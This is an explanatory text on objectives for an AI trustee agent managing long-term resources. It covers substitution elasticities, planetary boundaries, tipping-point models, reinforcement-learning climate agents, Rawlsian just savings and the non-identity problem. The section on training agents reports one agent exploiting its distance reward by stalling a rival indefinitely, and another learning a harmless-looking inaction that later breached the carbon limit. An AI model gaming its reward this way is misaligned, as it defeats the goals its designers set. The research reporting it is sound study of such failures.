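Economists measure how easily one thing replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which people change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. Suppose the region's output depends on the fund $K$, in billions of dollars, and the water $N$, in units:

$$Y=\left(0.5K^{r}+0.5N^{r}\right)^{1/r}$$

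The elasticity is $1/(1-r)$. The table shows how large a fund the region would need to keep output at its starting level as the water runs down.

| Water left (units) | Elasticity 2 ($r=0.5$) | Elasticity 1 ($r$ close to 0) | Elasticity 0.5 ($r=-1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 115 | 125 | 200 |
| 35 | 124 | 143 | 700 |
| 25 | 146 | 200 | no fund is enough |
| 0 | 291 | no fund is enough | no fund is enough |

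With an elasticity of 2, the expression inside the brackets starts at $0.5\sqrt{100}+0.5\sqrt{50}=8.54$. Without water, maintaining output requires $0.5\sqrt{K}=8.54$, so the fund must grow from 100 to about 291. With an elasticity of 0.5, maintaining output requires keeping $1/K+1/N$ at 0.03. If the region loses 10 of its 50 units of water, $1/N$ rises from 0.02 to 0.025, so $1/K$ must fall from 0.01 to 0.005, and the fund must double to 200. At about 33 units of water, $1/N$ alone reaches 0.03, and below that level no fund is large enough to maintain output. Daly made the same point about fishing, where more boats add nothing to the catch once fish are scarce.

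Even in the easy case, the fund can be too small. Save hard leaves a fund of 210, but replacing all the water at an elasticity of 2 would take 291. Pump half leaves 130 and needs 146. To keep output from falling, the elasticity must be at least 2.9 under Save hard, 6.3 under Pump half and 7.8 under Drain and invest. These figures also depend on the equal weights of 0.5 in the formula.

The formula also shows how much the wealth test can miss when a loss is large. At an elasticity of 2, a unit of water is worth about 1.4 billion dollars when the aquifer is full. At that price, Save hard passes the test even though it cuts output from 73 to 52.

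Estimates of the elasticity are few and mostly indirect. In 2018 Moritz Drupp inferred it from how much people at different incomes would pay for ecosystem services such as clean water and scenery. His average estimate was about 2, but the elasticity falls as those services approach the minimum people need. Drupp, Ben Groom and colleagues later pooled several hundred valuation studies and found that willingness to pay rose by about 0.8% for each 1% of extra income, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.3 in a formula like this one. Anil Markandya and Suzette Pedroso-Galinato compared national economies in 2007 and found values around 1 or higher for land.

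These estimates are close to one another but lead to very different answers. Compensating for the loss of all the region's water takes a fund of $291 billion at an elasticity of 2 and about $1,450 billion at 1.3. The people studied still had most of the stock in question, so the studies are also weak evidence about the last few units, which are the ones strong sustainability protects.

### The region under a floor

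A rule that the aquifer must not decline permits only Keep. If the designers judge 20 units to be critical, both Keep and Pump half pass. If they instead use the 33 units given by the formula with an elasticity of 0.5, only Keep passes.

To choose among these policies, the designers need to know only whether the critical level is above or below the 25 units that Pump half leaves, but even that may be unknown. If hydrologists think the critical level is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 40 units, Pump half has an even chance of leaving less than that level. A designer who wants to be safe would set the floor at 40, which permits only Keep.

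A safe minimum standard also needs a limit on cost. Suppose the agent must protect the water unless some generation would lose more than a quarter of its consumption, compared with Drain and invest. Under Pump half, generation 3 loses the most, 6 thousand dollars out of 34 thousand, or 18%, so a floor of 20 units still applies. Under Keep, generation 3 loses about 29%, so a floor of 33 units does not apply. If the comparison is with Drain and spend, however, generation 1 loses about 30% even under Pump half, and neither floor applies. The rule therefore has to specify the comparison, because otherwise the people alive now can escape the standard by comparing it with whatever they would most like to do.

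A floor on water also leaves everything else unprotected. A policy that kept all 50 units of water and spent the whole fund on generation 1 would satisfy it. Most supporters of strong sustainability want total wealth to be maintained as well.

### Planetary boundaries

In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed the best-known list of floors and ceilings, which sets limits for nine processes that keep the Earth close to the conditions of the past 12,000 years. These processes include climate, freshwater, biodiversity and the ozone layer. Scientists track each process with one or two measurable indicators, which the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK, 2025) calls control variables. One control variable for climate is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air.

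The latest annual assessment, PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), found that people have pushed seven of the nine processes past their boundaries. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, lists climate change, the loss of living nature, nitrogen and phosphorus flows, and synthetic substances in the high-risk zone, and land use, freshwater and ocean acidification in a lower zone of increasing risk. Only the ozone layer and aerosols, the fine particles in the air, remain within their limits. The journalist Andrea Thompson (2026) reports in *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them* that all seven indicators beyond their boundaries are at their worst recorded values. Carbon dioxide has reached 426 parts per million, above the boundary of 350 that the world passed in 1987.

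Each boundary marks the safe end of a range in which risk grows, so crossing one doesn't mean immediate collapse. Thompson quotes the Earth scientist Katherine Richardson, who compares crossing a boundary to having high blood pressure, which raises the risk of a heart attack without making one certain.

The assessment shows that the simple constraint is not enough for a trustee agent. An agent that may take only actions that keep carbon dioxide below 350 parts per million has no permitted action when the concentration is 426. Its designers need a second rule for stocks that are already past their limits, such as a minimum speed of recovery. To choose that speed, they must decide how much the people alive during the recovery should give up, which the limit doesn't determine.

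The planetary limits also don't set a local floor. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Freshwater change*, the freshwater boundary measures how far streamflow and soil moisture have moved from conditions that people had barely affected. Unusually wet or dry conditions now cover about twice as much land as before industrialisation. Neither streamflow nor soil moisture measures the level of an aquifer, so the region would have to work out its own floor.

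### Comparing objectives near a tipping point

Limits matter most where a small extra pressure can tip a system into a large change that is hard to undo. *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) compares three objectives in the simplest model that can tip in this way.

The environment is either prosperous or degraded. Each year a single decision-maker puts high or low pressure on it. In the prosperous state, low pressure yields a modest, guaranteed reward $r_l$. High pressure yields a larger reward $r_h$, but with probability $\delta$ the environment collapses and yields nothing. A degraded environment also yields nothing, and each year it recovers with probability $\rho$ if the decision-maker keeps the pressure low. The cautious policy always uses low pressure. The risky policy uses high pressure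 whenever the environment is prosperous.

Barfuss and colleagues score a policy by its average yearly payoff, with each later year weighted by a further factor $\gamma$. From the prosperous state, the two scores are

$$v_{\text{cautious}}=r_l,\qquad v_{\text{risky}}=r_h\,\frac{(1-\delta)\,(1-(1-\rho)\gamma)}{1-(1-\delta-\rho)\gamma}$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher. It is sustainable if its score never falls below a chosen minimum, $r_{min}$, in any state it eventually visits. It is safe if it ends up in the prosperous state and stays there. Barfuss and colleagues note that their version of sustainability resembles weak sustainability, because it depends only on payoffs. Their version of safety is a strong sustainability rule, because it protects a physical condition regardless of payoffs.

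They illustrate the model with rough timescales for real systems, assuming that farmland takes about 100 years to collapse under pressure and about 300 to recover. With payoffs of 1 for high pressure and 0.5 for low, a minimum of 0.3, and $\gamma$ at 0.97, all in the middle of the ranges they consider, the risky policy scores 0.77 and the cautious one 0.5. An agent that maximises discounted welfare therefore wears out the soil. Once the soil has collapsed, the people living on it have a score of 0.07, far below the minimum, so the optimal policy here is neither sustainable nor safe.

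Without discounting, the risky farming policy scores only 0.25 and the agent becomes cautious. But removing discounting doesn't always have this effect. If the environment has a 10% chance of collapsing each year and a 20% chance of recovering, the risky policy scores 0.6, so the agent still prefers it to the safe one.

Barfuss and colleagues found that a policy can have any combination of the three properties of being optimal, sustainable and safe, so meeting one objective doesn't guarantee meeting the others. When they varied all five parameters evenly between 0 and 1, the three objectives agreed in about 45% of cases. The most common disagreement was a policy that was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. These are shares of the model's parameter combinations, so they are weak evidence of how often the objectives conflict in real decisions.

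The results for the climate are less clear-cut. If business as usual would tip the climate within about 20 years, all three objectives favour caution. If tipping would take 50 years or more, welfare maximisation tends to favour the risky policy, while the other two still favour caution.

The model is deliberately simple, with two states, one decision-maker, and a reward of zero in the degraded state. Under its definition of safety, even a one-in-a-billion chance of collapse each year makes a policy unsafe, so a real agent would need a maximum acceptable probability of collapse as well as a floor.

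### Training agents to stay within limits

In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) gave an AI agent limits of this kind. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in a simulation and learns which ones bring the most reward. Their simpler simulation tracks excess carbon in the atmosphere, world economic output and accumulated knowledge of renewable energy. Each year the agent can do nothing, halve the economy's basic growth rate, make renewables cheaper relative to fossil fuels, or do both. Excess carbon starts at 240 billion tonnes and must stay below 345 billion. Annual output starts at 70 trillion dollars and must stay above 40 trillion.

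The survival reward is 1 for every year within both limits and 0 otherwise, so it is the closer of the two reward functions to a pure constraint. The distance reward grows with the distance between the current state and the limits, so the agent tries to maximise that distance. This reward lets extra output make up for extra carbon as long as neither limit is crossed, which means strong sustainability applies only at the limits.

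With enough training, the agent trained on the distance reward always reached a state with no excess carbon and ever-growing renewable energy, where it could stop intervening. The agent trained on the survival reward sometimes reached that state too, but at other times it settled in a fossil-fuel economy just inside the limits, where it had to keep intervening forever and could no longer reach the better state. Both outcomes satisfy the constraint, although later people would surely prefer the first.

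The agent found some successful paths that an earlier mathematical study had judged impossible. It first combined slower growth with support for renewables, then dropped the limit on growth in time to keep output above its floor. In a larger simulation with seven variables, it initially learned to do nothing between years 20 and 60. This looked harmless but broke the carbon limit after year 100, and only much longer training corrected it.

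The reward may explain part of the difficulty. Strnad and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.96. With yearly steps, an agent that stays within the limits for 100 years and then breaks them permanently still collects about 98% of the maximum survival reward. The agent therefore has little incentive to maintain the limits for people living more than a century from now, unless the designers forbid breaches instead of merely leaving them unrewarded.

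Strnad and colleagues plot the agent's success over the course of training, averaged over 100 runs. In the larger simulation, success fell again when training went on too long, apparently because the agent's stored experience ended up with too few examples of the crucial early years. Random errors in the agent's observations also greatly reduced its performance.

Later studies have mostly extended the simpler simulation. Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, compared four learning algorithms and three rewards. The rewards were the distance reward, a version of it that shrinks whenever the agent intervenes, and a simpler one that gives 1 for reaching the good state and −1 for crossing a limit. The distance reward gave the most consistent results. Success depended heavily on the starting state, and from some states every agent seemed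 certain to fail. Without enough renewable energy, a growing economy burns fossil fuels until carbon crosses the limit. Agents that succeeded intervened strongly in the first two decades or so, even when this reduced their reward.

Strnad and colleagues set the carbon limit at 345 billion tonnes, and Wolf and colleagues later set it at 600 billion. Without intervention, the simulation drifts to a stagnant fossil economy with carbon at 350 billion tonnes, which exceeds the first limit by 5 billion tonnes but is well within the second.

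In *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024), a single agent trained with the distance reward reached the good state in 87.7% of test runs. When six or eight agents shared the atmosphere and each had the same reward, they succeeded in 90% to 94% of runs after longer training. Success fell sharply when one agent was rewarded only for economic output, and an agent rewarded for maximising carbon overrode the others' efforts. Agents with the shared reward also did worse when one of them suffered less from climate damage. That agent pursued output because it had little evidence of its emissions' effects, much as people alive now do not experience the damage they leave behind.

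They also found that an agent could exploit the distance reward. Without discounting, an agent facing a carbon-maximising rival got more reward by slowing the rival down indefinitely than by reaching the good state, which ended the run. Discounting removed that incentive but gave less weight to the distant future.

*Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning* (2025) uses a related idea, Kate Raworth's "doughnut", which is the space between a social floor and an ecological ceiling. A learning agent moved a small economic model step by step into that space while avoiding outcomes that the researchers had marked as strongly undesirable.

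All this is early work on stylised models. Success in the carbon simulation means reaching unlimited economic output, which the equations allow because carbon is the only limit on output. A success rate of 88% would also be poor for a constraint on a real planet, where there is only one attempt. The agents learned by crossing the limits many times in simulation, so the safety of a trustee agent trained this way would be limited by the accuracy of its simulation.

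### Who sets the floors

Critics object that scientists can't identify the thresholds the rule depends on. In 2020, Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues examined results from 4,601 field experiments and rarely found a clear point at which ecosystems began to respond much more strongly to pressure. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* accepts that some ecosystems have tipping points, and that reducing the pressure afterwards may not restore them. It also notes many caveats about applying the idea of tipping points to the whole planet, where regions differ and interact.

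If damage increases gradually, setting a floor means deciding how much loss to accept. Barfuss and colleagues say that setting a boundary for a tipping point also involves a value judgement. The exact threshold is always uncertain, so people place the boundary at the cautious end of the range and have to decide how cautious to be. Living people make that judgement, and they have an interest in a floor low enough not to inconvenience them.

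But the other objectives also depend on contestable numbers, and a physical floor is easier to check than a shadow price. Anyone with a well can measure whether the water has dropped below 33 units. As with shadow prices, an outside body should set the floor, not the agent. That body could publish the range of expert estimates behind it so people can see how much risk they are accepting.

### The cost to people who are poor now

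Because strong sustainability protects natural stocks rather than people, it can require sacrifices from the poorest. In 1994 the economist Wilfred Beckerman called it morally repugnant, since it might oblige a poor country to spend heavily on saving every species of beetle while its citizens lacked food and clean water. Daly replied that any sensible version would protect natural capital as a whole, or the parts that people cannot replace, rather than every species.

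The reply narrows the conflict but doesn't remove it. In the model of Barfuss and colleagues, a safe policy can give the people living under it less than the minimum they need. Similarly, in the region, the Keep policy can meet a minimum of 18 thousand dollars a year for every generation while keeping at least 33 units in the aquifer. If the minimum is 19 thousand dollars, no policy meets both requirements.

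Designers can shorten the list of critical stocks, or allow stocks to fall below the floor when maintaining it would exceed a stated cost, as the safe minimum standard does. They can also keep the floor and change who pays for it. Households differ around the region's average of 18 thousand dollars, so a tax on the richest could spare the poorest most of the sacrifice. An agent that can only veto plans for the aquifer can't arrange such a tax, so it should at least report who would bear the cost of each veto.

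### Protecting something nobody needs

Robert Solow, whose work underlies the wealth test, argued in 1991 that people today owe later people a general capacity to live well, not any particular species of fish. Britain's experience with coal gives this view some support. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain would decline as its cheap coal ran out. An agent set to preserve coal for future Britons would have held back the industry that made them richer, to save a fuel that Britain stopped burning for electricity in 2024.

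The same mistake is possible in the region. If desalination becomes cheap, generation 3 has no special need for the 50 units that Keep leaves in the ground. Each person in that generation has 24 thousand dollars a year, but would have had 34 thousand under Drain and invest.

The usual reply is that it is better to wait before taking an irreversible step, since later people can pump water left in an aquifer but can't refill an empty one. This argument weakens with each generation that doesn't need the stock, and it is strongest for stocks with no foreseeable substitute. Nobody in 1865 could have named what would replace coal, but coal was only one way to get heat and motion. Nobody has proposed another way to do what the ozone layer does, and later people have needed the layer that the 1987 treaty protected.

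The agent could use Daly's third rule to tell the cases apart as evidence comes in. It could keep the floor in place until a substitute works at the scale required, then ask living people to lower it. A desalination plant that had supplied the region through a drought would be enough, but a promised one would not.

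## Saving what justice requires: the just-savings principle

Wealth tests and floors on natural stocks require the same of poor and rich societies. The just-savings principle instead sets how much each generation must save for the next according to how far its society has developed. The philosopher John Rawls proposed it in 1971, and his fullest account is in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999). An agent with this objective helps a society save until it can support just institutions, and then only has to preserve that ability.

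### Choosing without knowing one's generation

Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He calls this imagined situation the original position. The people choosing, the "parties", know general facts about the world but not their own class, talents, religion or aims. They want as many primary goods as they can get, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which help with almost any aim. Rawls argues that they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunity, then adopt the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they give the greatest benefit to the worst-off.

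The parties also don't know which generation they belong to, but this gives them no reason to agree to save, because Rawls assumes that they are all contemporaries. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and nothing the parties choose can change that. Either way, the parties keep more for themselves by saving nothing.

Rawls considered putting everyone who will ever live into the original position, but thought this would "stretch fantasy too far". Mogensen objects more specifically, in *The good news about just saving*, that the principle such an assembly chose would affect who is ever born, so nobody could say who belongs in the assembly. *The Intergenerational Original Position* (2017) concludes that no plausible choice of parties avoids this difficulty, which is a form of the non-identity problem.

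In 1971 Rawls explained why the parties in the original position would save by assuming that they represent family lines and care about their nearest descendants. Jane English objected that this builds the conclusion into the premises. Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, adds that most real people already care greatly about their children, yet we still have climate change. A failure to save is therefore probably not unfair because of a lack of affection.

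Rawls later replaced the family assumption with the condition that the parties must choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. People who would want their ancestors to have saved can't choose to save nothing. Brandstedt suspects that this condition is also ad hoc, because it serves no other purpose in the theory. Mogensen asks what "want" means here. The parties might most want their ancestors to have saved enormous amounts, and the condition would then lead to the harsh demands that Rawls hoped to avoid.

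Mogensen's own solution starts from Rawls's assumption that every generation complies with whatever principle the parties choose. If so, choosing to save nothing is evidence that earlier generations saved nothing. Evidential decision theory ranks options by how good an outcome one should expect given that one chose them, so parties who follow it count this evidence against saving nothing, even though their choice can't affect the past. They weigh what they would give up by saving against the evidence that they inherited more. Many philosophers reject evidential decision theory, and the solution doesn't settle how much the parties would save, because that depends on how they deal with uncertainty.

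In *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, Picchio (2024) addresses the parties' uncertainty about which generation they belong to. They might belong to the first generation to save, which receives nothing from earlier savings. In Picchio's example, every generation has an income of 2 if nobody saves. Under Rawls's principle, the first generation has 1, the second 3 and all later ones 5. Parties who looked only at the worst case would refuse to save, because 2 is better than 1. Picchio replies that the worst case is tolerable and the possible gain large, so the parties should choose the option with the best possible outcome. That reasoning favours a principle under which saving never stops and later generations get more than 5, and Picchio accepts this conclusion against Rawls.

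In the invented region, Save hard is the policy with the best possible outcome, which gives generation 3 $50,000 a year to spend. Picchio's argument excludes this policy only if $14,000 for generation 1 is intolerable. The result therefore depends on a judgement about the least that people can accept, which the parties' decision rule can't provide.

Rawls's later condition gives an agent's designers a practical test. Living people are also a later generation, so designers can show them a proposed savings rule and ask whether they wish their grandparents had followed it. The respondents would know how things turned out, so their answers would not come from behind a veil of ignorance. But the answers would balance surveys that ask people only what they would give up.

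### Two stages of saving

To find the right saving rate for a given level of wealth, the parties compare what they would be willing to set aside for their children and grandchildren with what they would feel entitled to claim from their own parents and grandparents. The fair rate is one that seems reasonable from both sides. They repeat this for every level of wealth to produce a schedule of rates, which are low for poor societies and higher for richer ones because richer societies can save with less hardship.

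Once a society has firmly established just institutions and everyone can exercise the basic liberties, justice no longer requires net saving, though people may save more if they wish. The society must still maintain those institutions and the capital that supports them, which for Rawls includes knowledge, culture and skills as well as machines. He expected this stage to require only modest wealth, and thought that great wealth beyond it was more likely to hinder than help.

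A welfare-maximising agent has no end point for saving. Rawls rejected pure time preference, but he shared Dasgupta's worry that maximising welfare without it could demand too much saving from poor generations. Arrow, in a 1973 review of Rawls's book, called that conclusion "offensive to common sense". A later model of Arrow's, which Mogensen cites, required the present generation to save at least two thirds of its output.

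The principle also limits what a society can do for people who are poor today. Rawls has the government raise the minimum income through taxes and transfers until either the society can no longer make the required savings or the taxes damage the economy so much that the poorest start to lose. Savings thus come before the difference principle but after basic liberties and fair opportunity. An agent following this order could not force people into more productive jobs to meet a savings target or spend the required savings on higher benefits.

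### Why maximin never saves

A simpler approach would be to apply the difference principle to generations directly. The agent would choose the policy under which the worst-off generation does as well as possible, a rule that economists call maximin. Arrow, Partha Dasgupta and Robert Solow worked out the consequences in 1973 and 1974. Suga and Udagawa (2007), in *Axiomatic Re-examination of the Maximin Principle in Arrow-Dasgupta Economy*, restate the basic model. Each generation $t$ inherits a stock $k_t$ of a single good, consumes $c_t$ and invests the rest, which grows by a factor $\gamma$ before the next generation inherits it:

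$$k_{t+1}=\gamma\,(k_t-c_t)$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 2 and the first generation inherits 10 units. If it consumes 5, the other 5 grow back to 10, and every generation can consume 5. If it consumes only 4, the next generation inherits 12, and every later generation can consume 6. Maximin rejects the second plan because the first generation gets 4 instead of 5, however many later generations would gain. It also rejects consuming more than 5, since some later generation would then have to consume less than 5. A poor society that follows maximin therefore stays as poor as it began.

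The difference principle works among contemporaries because the government can tax the rich to help the poor, but later generations can't send anything back to the first one. Rawls therefore replaced the difference principle with the savings principle between generations. The zero-saving result also depends on the simplicity of the model. HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* cites 1978 work by Edmund Phelps and John Riley in which generations overlap and people who save when young can receive something back in old age, so saving need not be zero.

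Arrow and Dasgupta also tried to make Rawls's family assumption precise. They kept maximin but let each generation's satisfaction include some concern for its descendants. Suppose that each generation gives the next one's welfare 80% of the weight it gives its own, that welfare is logarithmic, and that the first generation inherits 100 units. The best plan under maximin then alternates consumption between about 42 and 67 forever. The first generation saves, the second consumes the gains and passes on 100 units, and the cycle repeats.

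Suga and Udagawa object that this saw-tooth path is unequal and inconsistent over time. Under the plan, the second generation inherits about 117 units and consumes 67. But an agent that applied the same rule afresh at that point would have the second generation consume only 49. An agent that recalculated for each generation would abandon its own plan every time. Adding concern for descendants to maximin thus fails to produce the steady build-up that Rawls described.

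Arrow shows that adding up welfare gives the same answer as maximin when risk aversion becomes extreme. An agent with a very high $\mu$ would therefore refuse to let a poor generation save, much as a maximin agent does.

### A version an agent can compute

To turn Rawls's principle into an objective, designers need a threshold, a savings schedule and a cap on present sacrifice, and Rawls gives no figure for any of them.

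The threshold is the standard of living at which just institutions are secure. One starting point for estimating it is Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi's 1997 report that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income per person above Argentina's in 1975, which was 6,055 dollars in 1985 prices. But a country can keep holding elections while many of its citizens lack the liberties and opportunities that Rawls had in mind, so his threshold may well be higher.

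Suppose the region's designers choose $18,000 of yearly consumption per person. The table shows the lowest figure any generation gets under each policy, and how much generation 1 gives up compared with Drain and spend, the policy that is best for it.

| Policy | Lowest consumption (thousand dollars) | Meets the threshold of 18? | Sacrifice by generation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save hard | 14 (generation 1) | no | 48% |
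| Drain and invest | 20 (generation 1) | yes | 26% |
| Pump half | 19 (generation 1) | yes | 30% |
| Keep | 18 (generation 1) | yes | 33% |
| Drain and spend | 16 (generation 3) | no | 0% |

The same three policies pass as under the 18 thousand floor in the first section. Among them, the agent can choose the one that is best for generation 1, Drain and invest. It makes the same choice for any threshold above 16 thousand and up to 20 thousand, so the designers don't have to agree on an exact figure within that range. At 16 thousand or below, Drain and spend also passes, and the agent picks it instead. Above 20 thousand, no policy passes.

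A society that can't yet reach the threshold needs the savings schedule. Let $y$ be yearly income per person in thousands of dollars. One possible schedule is

$$s(y)=0.2\times\frac{y-10}{8}\ \text{ for }10\le y<18,\qquad s(y)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

Under the rising schedule, people with an income of 12 thousand dollars save 5% of it, people with 14 thousand save 10%, and people just below the threshold save nearly 20%. If every dollar invested adds 10 cents to yearly income from then on, a society needs about 40 years to get from 12 thousand to 18 thousand. A flat rate of 20% would take about 20 years, but would leave people only 9.6 thousand dollars to live on at the start instead of 11.4 thousand. Choosing between the two schedules means deciding how much hardship the first generation should bear to shorten the wait for the second.

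The schedule also leaves people with 10 thousand dollars or less saving nothing and staying where they are, as under maximin. Rawls wanted every generation to save something except in special circumstances. Designers could set a small minimum saving rate or, better, have richer regions provide the first investment.

The cap reflects Rawls's argument that the parties must be able to accept the savings rates in good faith if their society turns out to be poor. In the region, a cap of one third of what generation 1 could consume rules out Save hard and allows the three policies that meet the threshold. A cap of one quarter also rules out those three, and the only policy left, Drain and spend, leaves generation 3 below the threshold. The threshold and the cap then conflict, so the designers have to specify in advance which one takes priority.

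The averages in the table also don't show how the worst-off in each generation fare, and Rawls defined the savings principle from their standpoint. If the poorest tenth of generation 1 consume half the average, they have 10 thousand dollars a year under Drain and invest, well below the threshold. An agent that follows Rawls therefore needs forecasts for the poorest group, which are harder to make than forecasts of averages.

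None of these numbers account for water. Picchio points out that Rawls discusses saving and investment but leaves aside the conservation of natural resources. An agent with this objective alone would empty the aquifer. It would also have to look beyond generation 3, whose successors, under Drain and invest, inherit 165 billion dollars and no groundwater.

### When saving more is unfair

Rawls leaves a society free to save beyond the threshold, but Gaspart and Gosseries (2007), in *Are generational savings unjust?*, argue that this can be unfair. They apply maximin to the second stage, when just institutions are already in place, and conclude that Rawlsians should in principle regard both saving and running capital down as unfair, though they allow exceptions. They object to saving because whatever a generation passes on beyond what it inherited could have gone to its own worst-off members,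 and the people who receive it will be better off than those members were.

The region's five policies are too few to show the problem, so suppose the region could also mix Drain and invest with Drain and spend in any proportion, with results between those of the two.

| Rule | Generation 1 (thousand dollars) | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for generation 1 while everyone has at least 18 | 26.2 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
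| Make the worst-off generation as well off as possible | 23.7 | 23.7 | 24.4 |
| Drain and invest | 20.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 |

Compared with the nearly equal blend in the second row, Drain and invest takes 3.7 thousand dollars a year from each member of generation 1, or 3.7 billion in total. Shared among the poorest fifth of that generation, this would be almost 19 thousand dollars each. Gaspart and Gosseries's objection is strong here, because generations 2 and 3 would have about 24 thousand dollars without the extra saving.

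The case against saving more than the threshold has less force if the money would not reach the poor. If generation 1 stopped saving and its richest members spent the difference, its worst-off would gain nothing. An agent with no power over taxes can't guarantee that the poor would benefit. Forecasts are also uncertain, so an agent may need to save somewhat more than the threshold seems to require to be reasonably sure of meeting it. Designers should state the size of this extra amount so that people can tell it apart from saving for its own sake.

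The second stage is the most disputed part of the principle. Vrousalis, in *Gosseries on Intergenerational Savings* (2014), doubts that Gosseries has read Rawls correctly and finds the resulting view implausible in any case. Daniel Attas, in *A Transgenerational Difference Principle* (2009), treats just savings as a clause of the difference principle. On Picchio's reading, Attas's account lets a society save beyond the threshold if doing so benefits the least advantaged. Steven Wall, in *Just Savings and the Difference Principle* (2017), finds a tension in Rawls because the savings principle lets large gains for later people justify some sacrifice by poorer ones, while the difference principle does not.

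### Enough, or an equal share

The first row of the blends table shows a weakness in using the threshold as the only objective. Generation 1 lives well and each later generation is poorer than the one before, but nobody falls below 18 thousand dollars. Rawls would object, because he requires a society in the second stage to preserve its material base. An agent programmed with only the threshold would lack that requirement and would steer the region towards the lowest level the threshold permits.

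Gosseries, in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, compares theories by whether they forbid, allow or require each generation to save, or to leave less than it received. On a sufficiency view, such as the Brundtland Report's definition of sustainable development, each generation owes the next enough to meet its needs, so a rich generation may leave less as long as its successors stay above that threshold. An equality view objects to a decline even if everyone has enough. It can also object to an improvement, because the earlier generation ends up with less. Gosseries (2019), in *Are inequalities between us and the dead intergenerationally unjust?*, argues that even inequalities between living people and the dead can be unjust, though it doesn't follow that anyone acted unjustly.

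To apply a sufficiency standard, an agent needs only one threshold and a forecast of whether people will fall below it, whereas equality requires comparing how well whole generations live, even when their technologies and tastes differ. But sufficiency, like any constraint, doesn't rank the policies that satisfy it. Economists have proposed one remedy, the mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion, which combines a discounted sum of welfare with the welfare of the worst-off generation.

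Both views also let people alive now spend in advance what they expect later technology to provide. Suppose forecasters expect new inventions to add 5 thousand dollars a year to each person's consumption in generation 2 and 10 thousand in generation 3, whatever policy the region follows. Drain and spend then gives the three generations 27, 25 and 26 thousand dollars. It passes the threshold, is the best policy for generation 1, and has the highest minimum of the five policies. An agent with either objective would choose it. If the inventions never came, generation 3 would have 16 thousand dollars and no water. Designers can guard against this by making the agent apply the threshold to a forecast that includes only technology already in use.

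## When the agent's choice decides who will exist

So far, generation 3 has been the same people under every policy, only richer or poorer. In reality, the policy would also affect who is born. Sixty years of different jobs, wages and towns would lead people to meet different partners and have children at different times. Most of the people who would live on 16 thousand dollars a year after Drain and spend would never exist if the region chose Keep, so it is hard to say that Drain and spend makes them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Policies can also change how many people there will be, and some objectives then give strange answers.

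### The depletion case

Each person grows from one particular egg and sperm cell, and a different pair would have produced someone else. The philosopher Derek Parfit based the best-known version of the problem on this fact. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit (1984) claims that you would never have existed if your parents had conceived a child more than a month earlier or later than they did. Large policies change when people conceive children, and the effect spreads through later generations. Few people today could claim that they would exist if nobody had invented railways and cars. Parfit thinks it plausible that if a community chose between two large policies, nobody living there after one or two centuries would have existed under the other policy.

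In Parfit's main example, a community chooses between depleting and conserving certain resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries than Conservation would. For many centuries after that, life is much worse than it would have been, though still worth living. The argument that nothing is wrong with Depletion runs as follows:

1. The people of those later centuries exist only because the community chose Depletion.
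2. Their lives are worth living, so Depletion is not worse for them than never existing.
3. An outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, so the lower quality of life is no objection to Depletion.

Most people who consider the case reject the conclusion, and the proposed answers differ over which step to give up.

Parfit describes two versions. In Lesser Depletion, the later people are much better off than the community is now, but would have been better off still under Conservation. In Greater Depletion, they live only about as well as people will on average over the next century. Similarly, in the region, generation 3 consumes more than generation 1 under Drain and invest, though less than it would under Save hard. It consumes much less than generation 1 under Drain and spend.

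The problem doesn't arise for every long-term harm. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later, leaking radiation kills and injures thousands of people. Checking the tank would not have changed anyone's daily life, so the same people would have been born and would have escaped the disaster. An agent that ignored a slow chemical leak into the aquifer could harm particular people in the same way. A decision to drain the aquifer and spend the money is different, because it changes daily life from the start and so can affect who is born.

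### A failure without victims

If people sixty years from now complain that the agent gave bad advice about the aquifer, it could reply that most of them would not exist if it had advised otherwise. This is the non-identity problem. An agent for living people can usually name the person its mistake harmed, but a trustee agent that let Drain and spend go ahead could hardly name anyone in generation 3 who would have been better off under another policy.

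In "wrongful life" cases, a child with a serious genetic condition sues medical staff who failed to warn the parents of the risk. If warned, the parents would have had a different child, so the mistake did not make the child who sues worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, most courts reject such claims because negligence law requires someone to be worse off. If a law let people born later sue a trustee agent's operators, the operators could also argue that the claimants were no worse off, unless the law dropped that requirement.

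The problem also affects the wording of the objective. Suppose designers tell an agent never to harm future people, and define harm as making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. An agent that applied this definition literally would find that large policies do almost no harm to people living more than a century or so later, and would approve all of them. Designers therefore have to decide what the agent should protect, if not particular people.

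### Judging outcomes instead of harm to individuals

Parfit's own answer is that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. Under his Same Number Quality Claim, if two possible futures contain the same number of people, the one in which people live less well is worse, even if nobody would exist in both. It also covers private decisions. If a 14-year-old girl has a child and gives it a bad start in life, the claim implies that it would have been better if she had waited several years and had a different child with a better start. Philosophers call such principles impersonal because they don't depend on who the people are.

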